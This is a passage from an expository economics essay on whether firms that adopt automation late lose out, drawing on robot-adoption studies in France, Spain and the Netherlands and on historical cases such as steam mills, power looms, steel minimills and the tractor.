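The American result fits the argument of Aghion and colleagues that fierce competition discourages firms that are already behind. It is less clear why Europe should differ. Part of the reason may be statistical, since Campbell and Mau (2021), in a comment on the European study, argued that its patent result is not robust. Neither study measured robots, but computers per worker are closer to automation than patents are, so the European finding on computers is more relevant to whether rivals' success makes firms buy machines.

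### Scarce and ageing workers

A firm with no rivals may still automate because it can't find workers. This is the main alternative to the idea that firms automate because their competitors do, and it could easily produce the same pattern. When a region's welders retire faster than young people replace them, all its metalworking firms face the same shortage, and many will buy welding robots at around the same time without copying each other. Rising wages seem to have led American farmers to buy tractors in a similar way.

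Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories, and so makes machines that replace them more valuable. Countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots, especially in industries that relied heavily on middle-aged workers. Countries that are ageing fast may differ from others in many ways, such as how rich they are, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing. Later robot purchases can't have affected those birth rates, which rules out the possibility that robots caused the ageing, but low birth rates may still go together with other things that favour automation.

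Labour shortages can't explain the Italian result, because the informed and uninformed firms faced the same labour market. But the experiment doesn't show that rivals matter more than wages. Even without the information, the share of firms planning to have robots by 2027 was 14.5 points higher than the share that already had them. The information added 6.7 points, less than half as much. The planned increase without the information may reflect scarce workers, falling robot prices, subsidies or rivals that the firms already knew about, and the data don't separate these causes.

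Scarce labour and competition can also work together to make firms automate. In the earlier example of an old and a new plant, a wage rise made the old plant more expensive to run than a new one was to build and run. The wage rise alone gives the owner a reason to consider the machine. But if no competitor has it, every producer's costs rise together, and the price can rise to cover them. Once newcomers build plants with the machine, they hold the price down, and the owner who kept the old plant loses money on every unit.

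With AI, a shortage of workers may even slow adoption. Baumann and colleagues report that among firms that used AI little or not at all, the two most common obstacles were seeing no use for it and lacking people with the skills to work with it. Firms in the twelve-country survey that used AI chose their main reasons from a list. The most common was improving core processes, at 28 percent, and only 12 percent chose lower personnel costs. The list didn't include keeping up with competitors, so we can't tell how many firms would have chosen that.

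## What happened to manufacturers that did not install robots?

Manufacturers without robots have lost sales and jobs to rivals that had them, but the measured losses are modest and gradual, and the evidence that such firms closed is weak. Most of the evidence comes from France and Spain, where researchers could see which firms used robots and what then happened to their competitors.

### What firms with robots gained

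For *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu and colleagues used customs records, tax files, a government survey and suppliers' client lists to find out which French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The 598 buyers were 1 percent of the 55,390 firms but accounted for about 20 percent of manufacturing employment, because most robots went to large firms. Twelve of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer.

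Over those five years, hours worked at the robot buyers rose by 10.9 percent relative to firms in the same industry and area, after adjusting for initial size and productivity. Their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs) rose by 20 percent, while labour's share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points. Robot buyers that exported also seem to have cut their export prices by 1 to 6 percent, depending on how firms are weighted, though some of these estimates are not clearly different from zero.

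These gains are averages that count every firm equally, regardless of size. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the gain in value added fell to 9 percent and the gain in hours to 5 percent. The largest adopters, which can hurt the most rivals, therefore pulled ahead by less than the unweighted averages.

Koch and colleagues found similar gains in a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25 percent more than they otherwise would have and employed about 10 percent more people. The survey covered robots only every fourth year, so some of these firms may have had them for up to seven years. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023), in *Robots and Workers*, also report that value added and hours rose at Dutch adopters between 2009 and 2020. According to Koch and colleagues, Humlum (2019) found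 that Danish adopters expanded their output while replacing production workers with engineers, researchers and technicians.

### How much of the lead came from the robots?

Almost none of the adopters' lead in size came from robots. In the French data, the average firm that bought robots started out with more than twenty times as many working hours as the average firm that bought none, so growing 11 percent faster over five years added very little to its lead.

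It is harder to tell how much of the robot adopters' faster growth is due to selection. In a simple before-and-after comparison, Spanish adopters' output rose by about 28 percent more than that of other firms. In a 2020 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters, and the estimate fell to between 20 and 24 percent, depending on which characteristics they included. By that estimate, selection accounts for between an eighth and a quarter of the adopters' lead in growth.

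The true share may be larger, because some of the growth that Koch and colleagues credit to robots was probably under way before the robots arrived. To check their correction, they looked at whether firms that would have robots four years later were already pulling ahead. In the plain comparison they were, by about 7 percent. After the reweighting, the estimate was no longer statistically significant, which Koch and colleagues take as a sign that the correction works. But it lost significance because it became less precise, and it was still about 7 percent. An alternative set of controls reduced it to just under 5 percent.

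A study of French robot importers between 1994 and 2013 by Bonfiglioli and colleagues raises a more serious doubt. After a firm first imported a robot, its lead in employment over other firms gradually vanished, and its sales changed little. The study also compared firms by how many of their workers robots could initially replace and how well robots suited their industry. Compared with firms that had few replaceable workers, firms with many cut employment by about 0.36 percentage points a year more in industries well suited to robots than in industries less suited to them. The corresponding estimate for sales is a gain of about 0.6 points a year, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

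When Bonfiglioli and colleagues dropped every firm that had ever imported a robot, the estimated job losses from exposure stayed the same. They find this reassuring, since the remaining firms could have bought robots from French suppliers. It might equally mean that exposure reflects some other problem, or that these firms were losing work to rivals that had automated. The last explanation would be strong evidence that laggards lose out, but it doesn't fit well, because these firms' sales showed no sign of falling.

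Researchers disagree about how automation affects jobs partly because they define automation differently. Bonfiglioli and colleagues discuss a 2021 paper by Philippe Aghion and co-authors that uses the same French data but counts all investment in industrial equipment as automation, and finds that this investment creates jobs. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widened their own definition to include machines for lifting, loading and welding, the job losses became too small to distinguish from zero. They also cite Bessen and co-authors (2023), who found that more workers left Dutch firms after the firms sharply increased their spending on outside automation services. These findings don't show whether competitors without the machines lost customers.

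Firms that did not install robots might also have gained less from them than the adopters did. In *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption*, Koch and Manuylov (2022) found that robots raised productivity more in Spanish firms that were already productive, although this advantage weakened among the most productive firms. An inefficient firm would probably have gained less from the same robot. Some adopters later gave up their robots. Of the 644 firms in the Spanish survey that started using robots, only 397 reported using them continuously from then on.

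### What their rivals lost

To test whether robot users took business from other firms, Acemoglu and colleagues score each French firm by how much its sales overlap with those of robot buyers across 258 narrow industries. They then compare firms that share a main industry but differ in their other products. For example, one furniture maker might also make mattresses, a market where robot buyers dominate, while another also makes garden sheds, where robot buyers are rare.

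If the score rises by 10 percentage points, hours worked at the firm fall by 2.5 percent and its value added by 2.1 percent over the five years. The estimate for hours is reasonably solid, but the one for value added is not, since its margin of error easily includes zero. Both estimates give more weight to larger firms, and when every firm counts equally, the losses are about 1 percent each. A firm that faced the average level of robot adoption, about 20 points, would thus have lost between 2 and 5 percent of its hours in five years compared with a firm that faced none.

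The comparison provides little evidence about the smallest producers, such as the single-product workshops with eight employees that many people picture when they hear the word "laggard". French tax files don't break down small firms' sales by industry, so Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each small firm sells only in its main one. This gives all small furniture makers without robots the same score, so nothing can be learned by comparing them with each other. The result must come mostly from firms with several lines of business.

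Acemoglu and colleagues add up the gains and losses to see what happened to employment in the industry as a whole. A rise of 20 points in robot use goes with a fall of 3.2 percent. The adopters' own growth adds 0.7 percent, and the losses of their competitors subtract 3.9 percent. (This leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.)

The 3.9 percent looks too large to be business stealing alone. Robot buyers produced about a fifth of manufacturing value added, and their value added rose by 7.8 percent on the same weighted basis, a gain of roughly 1.6 percent of the manufacturing total. Even if all of that gain came from rivals, it would not easily explain why the rivals cut more than twice that share of the industry's hours. The paper's appendix has a more plausible number. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms within broader sectors, the estimated loss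 in a competitor's hours from a 10-point rise shrank from 2.5 to 1.1 percent, and the estimated fall in total employment shrank from 3.2 to 1.2 percent. Their eight estimates of the effect on competitors range from 0.6 to 2.5 percent. All eight are losses, which supports the direction of the finding, but the main text reports the largest.

In Spain, Koch and colleagues measured competition more simply, as robot users' share of sales in the firm's industry. They estimate that when this share rises from zero to one half, firms without robots lose about 10 percent of their jobs (8 to 10 percent in the 2020 revision) and 15 to 18 percent of their output (11 to 13 percent in the revision). Over the same change, firms with robots expand their output by about as much as the others lose, as one would expect if customers were switching to them.

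The French and Spanish estimates are surprisingly close when put on the same scale:

| Effect on a firm when robot users' share of its market rises by 10 points | France, larger firms count more | France, firms count equally | Spain, 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours (France) or jobs (Spain) | −2.5% | −1.0% | −1.6 to −2.0% |
| Value added (France) or output (Spain) | −2.1% | −1.0% | −2.3 to −2.7% |
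| Chance of closing | not observed | not observed | +0.3 points |

But the Spanish measure is flawed because robot users' share of sales rises automatically if firms without robots shrink for any reason, such as cheap imports, which makes robots look like the cause. Koch and colleagues report similar results using the share of firms with robots, which is less open to this problem. They also tried the number of robots installed in each industry, recorded by the International Federation of Robotics, which avoids the problem altogether. They describe those results as similar too, but in their tables the effect on jobs at firms without robots is close to zero and not statistically significant. The effect on output is significant in most versions from 2019 and in none from 2020. Counting robots differs from counting the firms that use them, so the two measures needn't agree, but the weaker results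 make the Spanish job losses less certain than the summaries of the paper suggest.

Selection affects the estimates for rivals as well as adopters. Suppose again that Alder, the furniture maker, wins a contract with a retail chain that used to buy from Birch, then buys a robot to keep up with its orders. Birch has lost business to a firm with a robot, but it would have lost just as much if Alder had hired more carpenters instead. Neither the French nor the Spanish study uses an outside cause of adoption to separate losses like Birch's from losses caused by robots.

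Some Spanish firms without robots also seem to have had problems of their own. Koch and Manuylov found that productivity in Spanish manufacturing fell by about 6 percent in the years before the financial crisis, largely because of firms that did not adopt robots. A firm can lose customers to a rival that uses robots, but this doesn't make its own workshop less efficient, except perhaps by leaving staff and machines idle, so part of the decline probably had nothing to do with robots. These productivity figures depend heavily on the method. In the 2019 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues estimated that productivity tripled between 1990 and 2016.

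In a Dutch study, *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023) also find that firms did worse when competitors in their industry adopted robots. They report that the loss fell on workers whose tasks robots can do, such as those in routine manual jobs, while other workers in the industry benefited. Someone who assembles parts by hand can therefore lose out when a competitor buys a robot, even if their own employer never does. A later version of the paper (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) still finds lower earnings and employment among these directly affected workers.

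Rivals probably suffer more when customers can easily switch. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that exposure to robots raised a firm's sales more in industries whose products are close substitutes, though the difference is only just statistically significant. Most of those extra sales presumably come from competitors.

None of these estimates covers competition from abroad. The French score counts only robot buyers in France, so a French car-parts supplier that lost its orders to an automated plant in Slovakia would not be counted as harmed by robots. This omission matters most for China. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a feature by the American think tank CSIS, credits advanced automation with helping Chinese manufacturers outcompete foreign ones. Automation may well have helped, but China also had cheap labour, subsidies and a huge home market. Isolating the effect of robots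 would require comparing foreign firms whose Chinese rivals had automated with similar firms whose Chinese rivals had not. Recent research on China does not make this comparison. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025), for instance, studies employment in whole prefectures and finds that robots offset some of the jobs lost when exports slowed.

### Did they close, or did someone buy them?

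A chart in the Spanish study by Koch and colleagues seems to show that firms without robots declined steeply. Between 1998 and 2016, firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50 percent, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 percent.

The chart includes only firms that stayed in the survey for all 27 years, fewer than 100 of the roughly 5,500 that took part at some point. The numbers of observations imply 25 adopters and 63 non-adopters. The chart leaves out every firm that closed, so it can't show whether laggards went out of business. If many did, it makes firms without robots look healthier as a group than they were. It also leaves out firms founded after 1990, some of which may have grown fast without robots. And it doesn't correct for selection, although the adopters were larger and more productive to begin with.

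In the 2019 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues estimate that when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to one half, a firm without robots becomes 2.4 percentage points more likely to close in the next period. Their revised estimate is 1.6 points. They also became more cautious, describing "significantly higher exit rates" in the first version but "some weak evidence" where they present the numbers in the revision.

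That caution seems right, because the estimate of 1.6 points is about one and two-thirds times its standard error, which falls short of the usual standard for significance. It becomes even less certain when Koch and colleagues control for the characteristics of firms and industries. When they instead measure the number of installed robots, the effect is significant only with those controls. In that version, a doubling of the robots in an industry raises the chance of closing by about 0.9 points.

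These numbers are small next to a loss of 10 percent of jobs, but they could add up. The "next period" appears to be the following year. If so, with an extra risk of 1.6 points a year, about 15 more firms in every hundred would close over a decade. If it means the four years until the survey next asks about robots, the number is closer to 4. Either way, most of the firms without robots would still be open. A rise in robot users' share of sales from zero to half is also a very large change. In Koch and Manuylov's sample, the share of Spanish firms with robots rose from 17 percent in 1990 to 35 percent in 2014.

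The VoxEU summary reports the loss of 10 percent of jobs and adds that the "same logic" applies to output and survival. This is easy to misread as saying that 10 percent of the firms close, which Koch and colleagues did not find.

The French study leaves out firms that closed, so it can't show whether rivals' robots drove firms out of business, and it may understate the harm to firms without robots. The firms hit hardest may have closed before 2015. Some of their customers may then have moved to surviving firms without robots, which would make those firms' losses smaller than if every firm had stayed open.

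The biggest gap in the evidence is takeovers. We have estimates of how much laggards shrink and rough ones of how often they close, but none of how often their rivals buy them. A firm that is slowly losing customers may be worth more to a competitor than to its owner, and the competitor may want its staff, site or order book. A takeover is therefore a natural end for a laggard, but in the data it would look like success for the adopter and would not show up as an outcome for the firm it bought. Koch and Manuylov exclude firms that went through mergers or other major changes of structure, which is sensible for measuring productivity but rules out counting takeovers. Acemoglu and colleagues note whether a French firm belongs to a larger group, but use this only to make their comparisons fairer.

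## How long do producers with old machines survive?

The studies of robots end while robots are still spreading, so they can't show what eventually happens to producers who keep their old equipment. We do know what happened to such producers when older technologies spread, although none of those technologies matches robots or AI exactly, and some are not automation in the strict sense.

### Water mills and steam mills

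In 1850 most American flour and lumber mills ran on water power. To study how steam replaced it, Hornbeck and colleagues digitised the surviving census forms of individual mills, about 80,000 records from 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. The switch to steam was not automation by Restrepo's definition, because the steam engine replaced a waterwheel and took over none of the miller's tasks. But steam and water mills competed unusually directly. They made the same products from the same grain and logs, and sold them to the same local customers because flour and lumber were expensive to transport.

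Steam powered about 10 percent of the mills in 1850 and about 45 percent in 1880, according to an earlier version of the study by Hornbeck and colleagues. In 1880, the steam mills took in 58 percent of the revenue. New mills accounted for most of the growth in steam use. Among mills that had opened since the previous census, 29 percent used steam in 1860 and 47 percent in 1880. Among surviving water mills, only 8 percent had switched to steam in 1860 and about 12 percent in 1880. New mills were thus roughly four times as likely to use steam, even though existing mills tended to be larger and had more to gain from it.

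Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching to steam cost a water mill about two months' revenue, and that about 93 percent of this was the sunk cost of the waterwheel and dam. They inferred these figures from differences between the choices of new and existing mills, and assumed that the water equipment had no resale value apart from the mill. If millers could sell some of it, the sunk share was smaller.

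### Why the waterwheel outlived its first users

Only 2 percent of the mills active in 1880 had existed in 1850. One might expect the waterwheels to have gone with the millers who built them, but new millers kept building more. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in. By their estimates, steam reduced the cost of each extra unit of output by 9 percent, but it raised the fixed yearly cost of running a mill from about 270 to about 760 dollars. A rough calculation from these figures, which ignores changes in the price of flour, shows how a miller became tied to water:

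1. A small miller opens with typical sales of 2,500 dollars a year. A steam engine would let him sell more and earn about 230 dollars extra before fixed costs, but those costs would be 490 dollars higher. He sensibly builds a waterwheel for about 430 dollars.
2. His mill survives and grows. Once it sells 6,000 dollars' worth a year, steam would leave him about 70 dollars a year better off.
3. By now engines have become cheaper, and one costs the same as a waterwheel. A newcomer of his size would buy the engine. He already has a wheel, so he would be spending 430 dollars to gain 70 a year. That takes six years to pay off, in a trade where about four in five mills disappear within ten. He keeps the wheel.
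4. Eventually he closes, and another small miller opens nearby with a new waterwheel.

Each of these millers makes a good decision, and may even foresee being tied to water later. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that in 1850, a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if starting afresh were tied to water in this way. Their simulations suggest that steam would have reached 30 percent of mills in 1854 if switching had been free, and only in 1877 if it had been impossible. Steam actually reached that share roughly halfway between those dates.

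The cycle starts only if the new technology has high fixed costs. In the simulations, a technology with low fixed costs came close to its final share of users within a year, compared with 16 years for one with high fixed costs.

### Did steam drive the water mills out?

Water mills survived at higher rates than steam mills. Of the water mills active in 1850, 21 percent were still there in 1860, compared with 14 percent of the steam mills, and the difference persisted over the next two decades. Steam mills were larger, but they had to cover high fixed costs even in a bad year. Steam power gained ground even though a miller who adopted it was more likely to disappear than one who didn't.

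These survival rates are probably too low for both kinds of mill, because Hornbeck and colleagues traced mills between censuses mainly by business name, industry and location. A mill that changed its name when it was sold could have been counted as closed.

Comparing counties is a better test of whether steam hurt existing mills. Rivers and hills determined how much water power a county could use, and steam spread faster where water power was scarcer. Hornbeck and colleagues compared counties that differed by one standard deviation in water power, adjusting for access to coal, markets and navigable water. In 1850, the counties with less water power had 65 percent fewer water mills, and their mills' total revenue was about 59 percent lower. Over the next ten years, their number of mills grew by 22 percent more than in the other counties, and their revenue by 21 percent more. They continued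 to gain until 1880, when the revenue gap was down to about 28 percent, based on adding up the estimates for the three decades.

Existing mills did not share in this growth. In the 1850s, new mills opened at a 33 percent higher rate in the county with less water power, but existing mills survived at a 24 percent lower rate. Since only about a fifth of mills survived a decade, this means roughly five more closures per hundred mills. Steam mills' own tendency to close explains less than one of those five closures. Mills on poor streams may also have been weaker in other ways. Still, this is better evidence than the robot studies that new machines drove competitors out of business, because geography, rather than the mills' own success, determined where steam spread fastest.

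The savings of individual mills can explain only part of the counties' growth. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute the rest to local know-how, which made each steam mill more productive as more mills in its county used steam. Without this effect, their model produces only half of the extra growth in revenue. A county with few waterwheels to abandon therefore had a lasting advantage. In the simulations, it reaches the average county's eventual share of steam mills 38 years sooner.

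According to the model, the arrival of steam left the owners of the original mills worse off overall. They could switch to steam, but that option was worth less to them than the business they lost to newcomers. They would not have benefited from steam even if switching had been free, because free switching would also have brought in more competitors. The main winners were buyers of flour and lumber.

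### The handloom weavers

The power loom comes much closer to automation than the steam engine does, because it took over the weaver's work of passing the shuttle back and forth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives estimates for the British cotton industry:

| Year | Power looms' share of cloth | Power looms (rounded) | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
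| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 250,000 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Spinning machines had created most of the weavers' jobs. From the 1780s, spinning factories flooded the market with cheap yarn, and turning it into cloth required more weavers. The same factories destroyed hand spinning, which women and children did at home. The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* calls this loss an earlier and more significant case of technological unemployment.

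By 1832 power looms wove more than half of all cotton cloth, yet the number of handloom weavers was only 5 percent below its peak. Demand for cloth had grown so much that hand weavers could lose market share without losing much work. They also kept working as their pay fell. Between 1793 and 1817 their pay relative to building labourers' was nearly double its earlier level. Their earnings collapsed in the 1820s, and by the middle of the century building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers.

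Low pay kept the handloom in use. Its main running cost was the weaver's own living, which he could cut a long way before he gave up, whereas the owner of an old factory can't reduce most of its running costs. By Allen's figures, a standard piece of printing cloth woven by hand cost 300 pence at the high earnings of 1800–1817. A power loom could match this if its shuttle crossed the cloth 33 times a minute on average, and the first commercially successful one, William Horrocks's, managed 35. If weavers had earned only 70 percent of a labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute to compete. Manufacturers did not reach that speed until around 1820.

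Allen uses this calculation to argue that high wages made the power loom worth inventing. It also implies that weavers could compete with the power loom for years by accepting lower pay, but not indefinitely, because the machines kept getting faster and weavers still had to earn enough to live. Power looms averaged about 100 crossings a minute by 1836 and 130 after improvements in 1842.

Linen weaving in Ulster supports this account. The power looms that wove cotton could weave linen with only minor changes. In the 1840s, they had nearly replaced hand weaving of cotton in Britain, but Irish weavers still made linen by hand because labour in Ireland was too cheap for the machine to save much. After the Famine, deaths and emigration pushed wages up, and power looms spread in the 1850s. Wages may not explain everything, since Allen also cites a historian who argues that the looms needed further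 technical adjustments before they were profitable for every kind of linen.

Power-loom factories had an advantage in delivery as well as price. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, a factory could fill an order quickly and on time, whereas an employer of cottage weavers couldn't predict within two or three weeks when all his cloth would come back from the villages. Cottontown, a local-history website, reports that some mill owners with power looms still gave work to handloom weavers but laid them off first in bad times.

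The weavers could hardly have bought the machine themselves. Allen estimates that the smallest efficient weaving mill, with 100 looms and a steam engine, cost about £4,500, or about 165 years' pay for one of the women who worked the looms. In Coventry in the 1850s, silk-ribbon weavers did run power looms in their cottages from a shared engine, but their costs were higher than a factory's. As they were outcompeted, most weavers saw their pay fall for years and then left the trade.

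The power loom did not cause all of the weavers' distress. *The Industrial Revolution* points out that the power loom was still at an early stage in 1813, when about 10,000 weavers went on strike.

### Cotton spinners in France and steelmakers in America

Producers who adopt early can also disappear. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) compares French cotton-spinning plants of the early nineteenth century with those of the 1840s. The early plants used machines to do the work of hand spinners, but their productivity varied enormously. By the 1840s the least productive plants had disappeared, which accounted for much of the industry's productivity growth.

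The weak plants had spinning machines too, so their failure does not prove that competition eliminates laggards. Juhász and colleagues attribute their weakness to the move from cottages to factories, which the machines required. Nobody yet knew how to organise a factory well, so owners learned by trial and error, and later ones could copy the layouts that worked. Some of the plants that failed had therefore adopted the machines too early to learn from others' mistakes.

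American steel is a more recent case, though only partly one of automation. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace, so it doesn't need the coke ovens and blast furnaces of a traditional steelworks, or the workers who run them. In *Reallocation and Technology*, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) followed American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. They attribute about a third of the industry's large productivity gain to minimills replacing traditional works. Competition from minimills also shifted production among the traditional works towards the more productive ones, which closed much of the productivity gap between traditional works as a group and minimills.

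Many traditional steelworks were still operating after four decades of this competition. They survived longest in products such as sheet steel, which minimills could not make well until late in the period. The effect of tougher competition seems to have depended on how far behind a producer was, as Aghion and colleagues argue about its effect on innovation.

The four cases ended very differently:

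| Case | Was it automation? | Time to displacement | Who adopted | How the old producers ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American mills, water to steam | No, one power source replaced another | Unfinished after 30 years, with water power still in use in the 20th century | Mostly newly opened mills | Most closed within a decade, as did most steam mills |
| British cotton weaving | Largely | About 40 years from the first commercial power looms to 95% of cloth | Factory owners | Falling pay, then leaving the trade |
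| French cotton spinning | Yes, but the weak plants had the machines too | A few decades for the weakest plants to disappear | Every plant in the study | The least productive closed |
| American steel, traditional works to minimills | Partly | Unfinished after 40 years | Mostly new plants | Weak works shrank or closed, and stronger ones survived |

### Laggards today

Competition has not eliminated unproductive firms from modern economies. *The Best versus the Rest*, an OECD paper by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), compares the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry worldwide with the rest. In manufacturing, output per worker grew by nearly 3 percent a year among the leaders between 2001 and 2013, and by little more than half a percent among the others. If laggards had to catch up or close within a few years, a gap like this should not keep widening. But the leading group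 changes from year to year, so the comparison doesn't follow the same firms. A firm can also be unproductive because of bad management or a poor location, even with new machines.

An industry can have laggards for decades without the same firms lagging throughout. Another OECD study, *Laggard Firms, Technology Diffusion and Its Structural and Policy Determinants* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2020), found that the least productive firms tend to be younger and smaller than the rest. On average they catch up, though more slowly in industries that depend heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. Many of them are new firms rather than old survivors. The same was true of American water mills in 1880, three-quarters of which had opened within the previous ten years.

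## Were farmers who mechanised late driven out?

Farming comes closer than most industries to the textbook case in which producers who adopt new technology late must lose out. A wheat farmer sells the same wheat as thousands of others, at a price none of them can set, so he can't keep customers by delivering faster or knowing them well. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane argued that this puts farmers on a technology treadmill, where they must keep adopting new methods just to earn what they earned before.

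### The technology treadmill

Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $5 to grow, including a fair wage for the farmer's family. Then a new machine cuts the cost to $4.

1. A few farmers buy the machine. They add too little wheat to affect the price, so they earn an extra $1 on every bushel.
2. Their neighbours notice and buy it too. Output rises and the price starts to fall.
3. The price reaches $4. The early adopters' extra profit is gone, and anyone who adopts now earns only the ordinary return that he had before the machine existed.
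4. Farmers who still use the old method lose $1 a bushel, or accept less for their own labour.
5. Adopters, who can work more land than before, take over the fields of those who give up. Then another machine comes along and the process starts again.

Late adopters end up no better off than before, but they avoid a loss. Early adopters' extra profit is partly a reward for risk, since the first buyers of a machine have to discover its faults. *Extension's Role in Reducing Uncertainty for New Technology Adoption*, published in Choices, describes early adopters as especially vulnerable for this reason.

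The alternatives in the fourth step lead to very different outcomes. If the family's own labour makes up $2 of the $5 cost per bushel, a farm without the machine can sell at $4, cover its other costs of $3 and have $1 left for the family. On 10,000 bushels, the family's income falls from $20,000 to $10,000, but they can still pay their bills and may carry on for years, as the handloom weavers did.

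Cochrane's account depends on farmers being price-takers, meaning that each is too small to affect the price. A few large producers might hold back output to keep the price near $5, but no single wheat farmer can. Land must also be available to buy or rent, or adopters could not expand.

The third assumption is that demand barely responds to price. If people buy only 0.2 percent more wheat when its price falls by 1 percent, a drop from $5 to $4 increases sales by 4 percent. If the machine lets each family work 50 percent more land with the same yield per acre, about three in ten families are no longer needed, however well they farm. When cloth became cheaper, by contrast, sales rose so much that most hand weavers stayed in work for years.

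According to the Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agriculture, the data robustly confirm the treadmill. But it is easier to confirm that early adopters profit most and that prices then fall than to show that farmers left because they hadn't adopted.

### The tractor

The tractor is the best-documented case. The figures below come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The West North Central region includes Iowa, Kansas and the Dakotas, and the East South Central includes Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

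| Year | Farms with a tractor, United States | West North Central | East South Central | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 44.7% | 3.6% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 71.8% | 18.8% | 88% |
| 1959 (power: 1960) | 72.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 97% |

Tractors pushed down crop prices in a way that Cochrane's example leaves out, by freeing land that had been used to feed horses and mules. In 1915 these animals consumed the crops from about 93 million acres in America. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers could use the rest to grow food and fibre for people. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost surely lowered crop and livestock prices. A farmer who kept his horses would therefore have earned less for his wheat because other farmers had got rid of theirs.

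However, his costs fell too. As demand for horses shrank, their price dropped, and in 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Cheaper crops also meant cheaper feed. In the treadmill example, this is like the old method's cost dropping from $5 to $4.50 while the price falls to $4. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the spread of tractors on the Great Plains delayed their adoption in the South by making horses and mules cheaper there. Horse breeders and others with money tied up in horses lost the most from the fall in horse prices.

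For a long time, tractors also couldn't do all of a horse's work. Early models could plough, but a tractor that could weed between rows of growing crops didn't appear until 1924. Rubber tyres, which made tractors useful for hauling, followed in the 1930s. Many farmers adopted tractors for ploughing but were late to mechanise their other work, and in 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still kept horses or mules.

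Farm size helps explain who bought first. Economic historians often calculate the threshold acreage above which a machine pays for itself, as Paul David did for the mechanical reaper in the nineteenth-century Midwest. If a reaper cost $40 a year to own and saved $1 an acre in harvest wages, it would pay for itself on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rose the next year so that it saved $1.60 an acre, the threshold would drop to 25 acres, and a farmer with 30 acres, who would previously have lost money on a reaper, would now save money by buying one.

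Olmstead and Rhode have several objections to using this method for tractors. Researchers disagree about whether the tractor or the horse had the higher fixed costs, since a horse has to be fed whether or not it works. Most studies find that the two cost about the same, so a small error in any price changes the threshold a lot. Farmers could also change their acreage to suit the machine. In a survey of tractor owners in North and South Dakota, 44 percent had added land after buying a tractor, an average of 139 acres.

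Using state averages for 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode jointly estimated the effects of farm size and tractor ownership on each other, and found that each increased the other. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase in those odds raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent. But growth in farm size accounted for only about 8 percent of the increase in the odds between 1920 and 1960. A fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages accounted for another 22 percent. Most of the rest probably came from better tractors and from farmers learning about them.

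Olmstead and Rhode estimate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, nearly a quarter more than there were, and the average farm would have had 239 acres instead of 297. They began with the labour the tractor saved, at least 3.44 billion hours a year by 1960. That is the work of about 1.72 million people, or 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. They converted this to farms by dividing by 1.8, the number of workers per farm in 1960, which had stayed between about 1.7 and 2.1 since 1910.

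Olmstead and Rhode call this a crude calculation, and it depends on the assumption that the number of workers per farm would have been the same without tractors. Even if it is right, it shows only that fewer farms were needed. The farms that disappeared may have been those without tractors, but some may have belonged to tractor owners who retired or went bankrupt. By this conservative estimate, nearly three-quarters of the fall in farm employment had other causes.

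### Driven out or drawn away?

A farmer who gives up because he is losing money has been outcompeted, but one who leaves for a car factory job that pays twice as much may have had a sound farm. Either way there is one fewer farm, and a neighbour with a tractor may buy the land, so neither change shows why the farmer left.

American farm wages rose sharply from the mid-1930s, which suggests that towns attracted most of the people who left farming after that, rather than machines pushing them out. If machines had pushed them out, they would have competed for the remaining farm work and wages should have fallen. When workers leave for towns, farm labour becomes scarce, wages rise and farmers use machines to replace the people who have gone.

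The timing also supports this. The spread of tractors slowed during the Depression, when farm losses were presumably at their worst, and sped up during and just after the Second World War, when jobs in towns were plentiful. The large decline in the farm population came after 1940. In the South, where tractors had been rare, they spread especially fast after the war.

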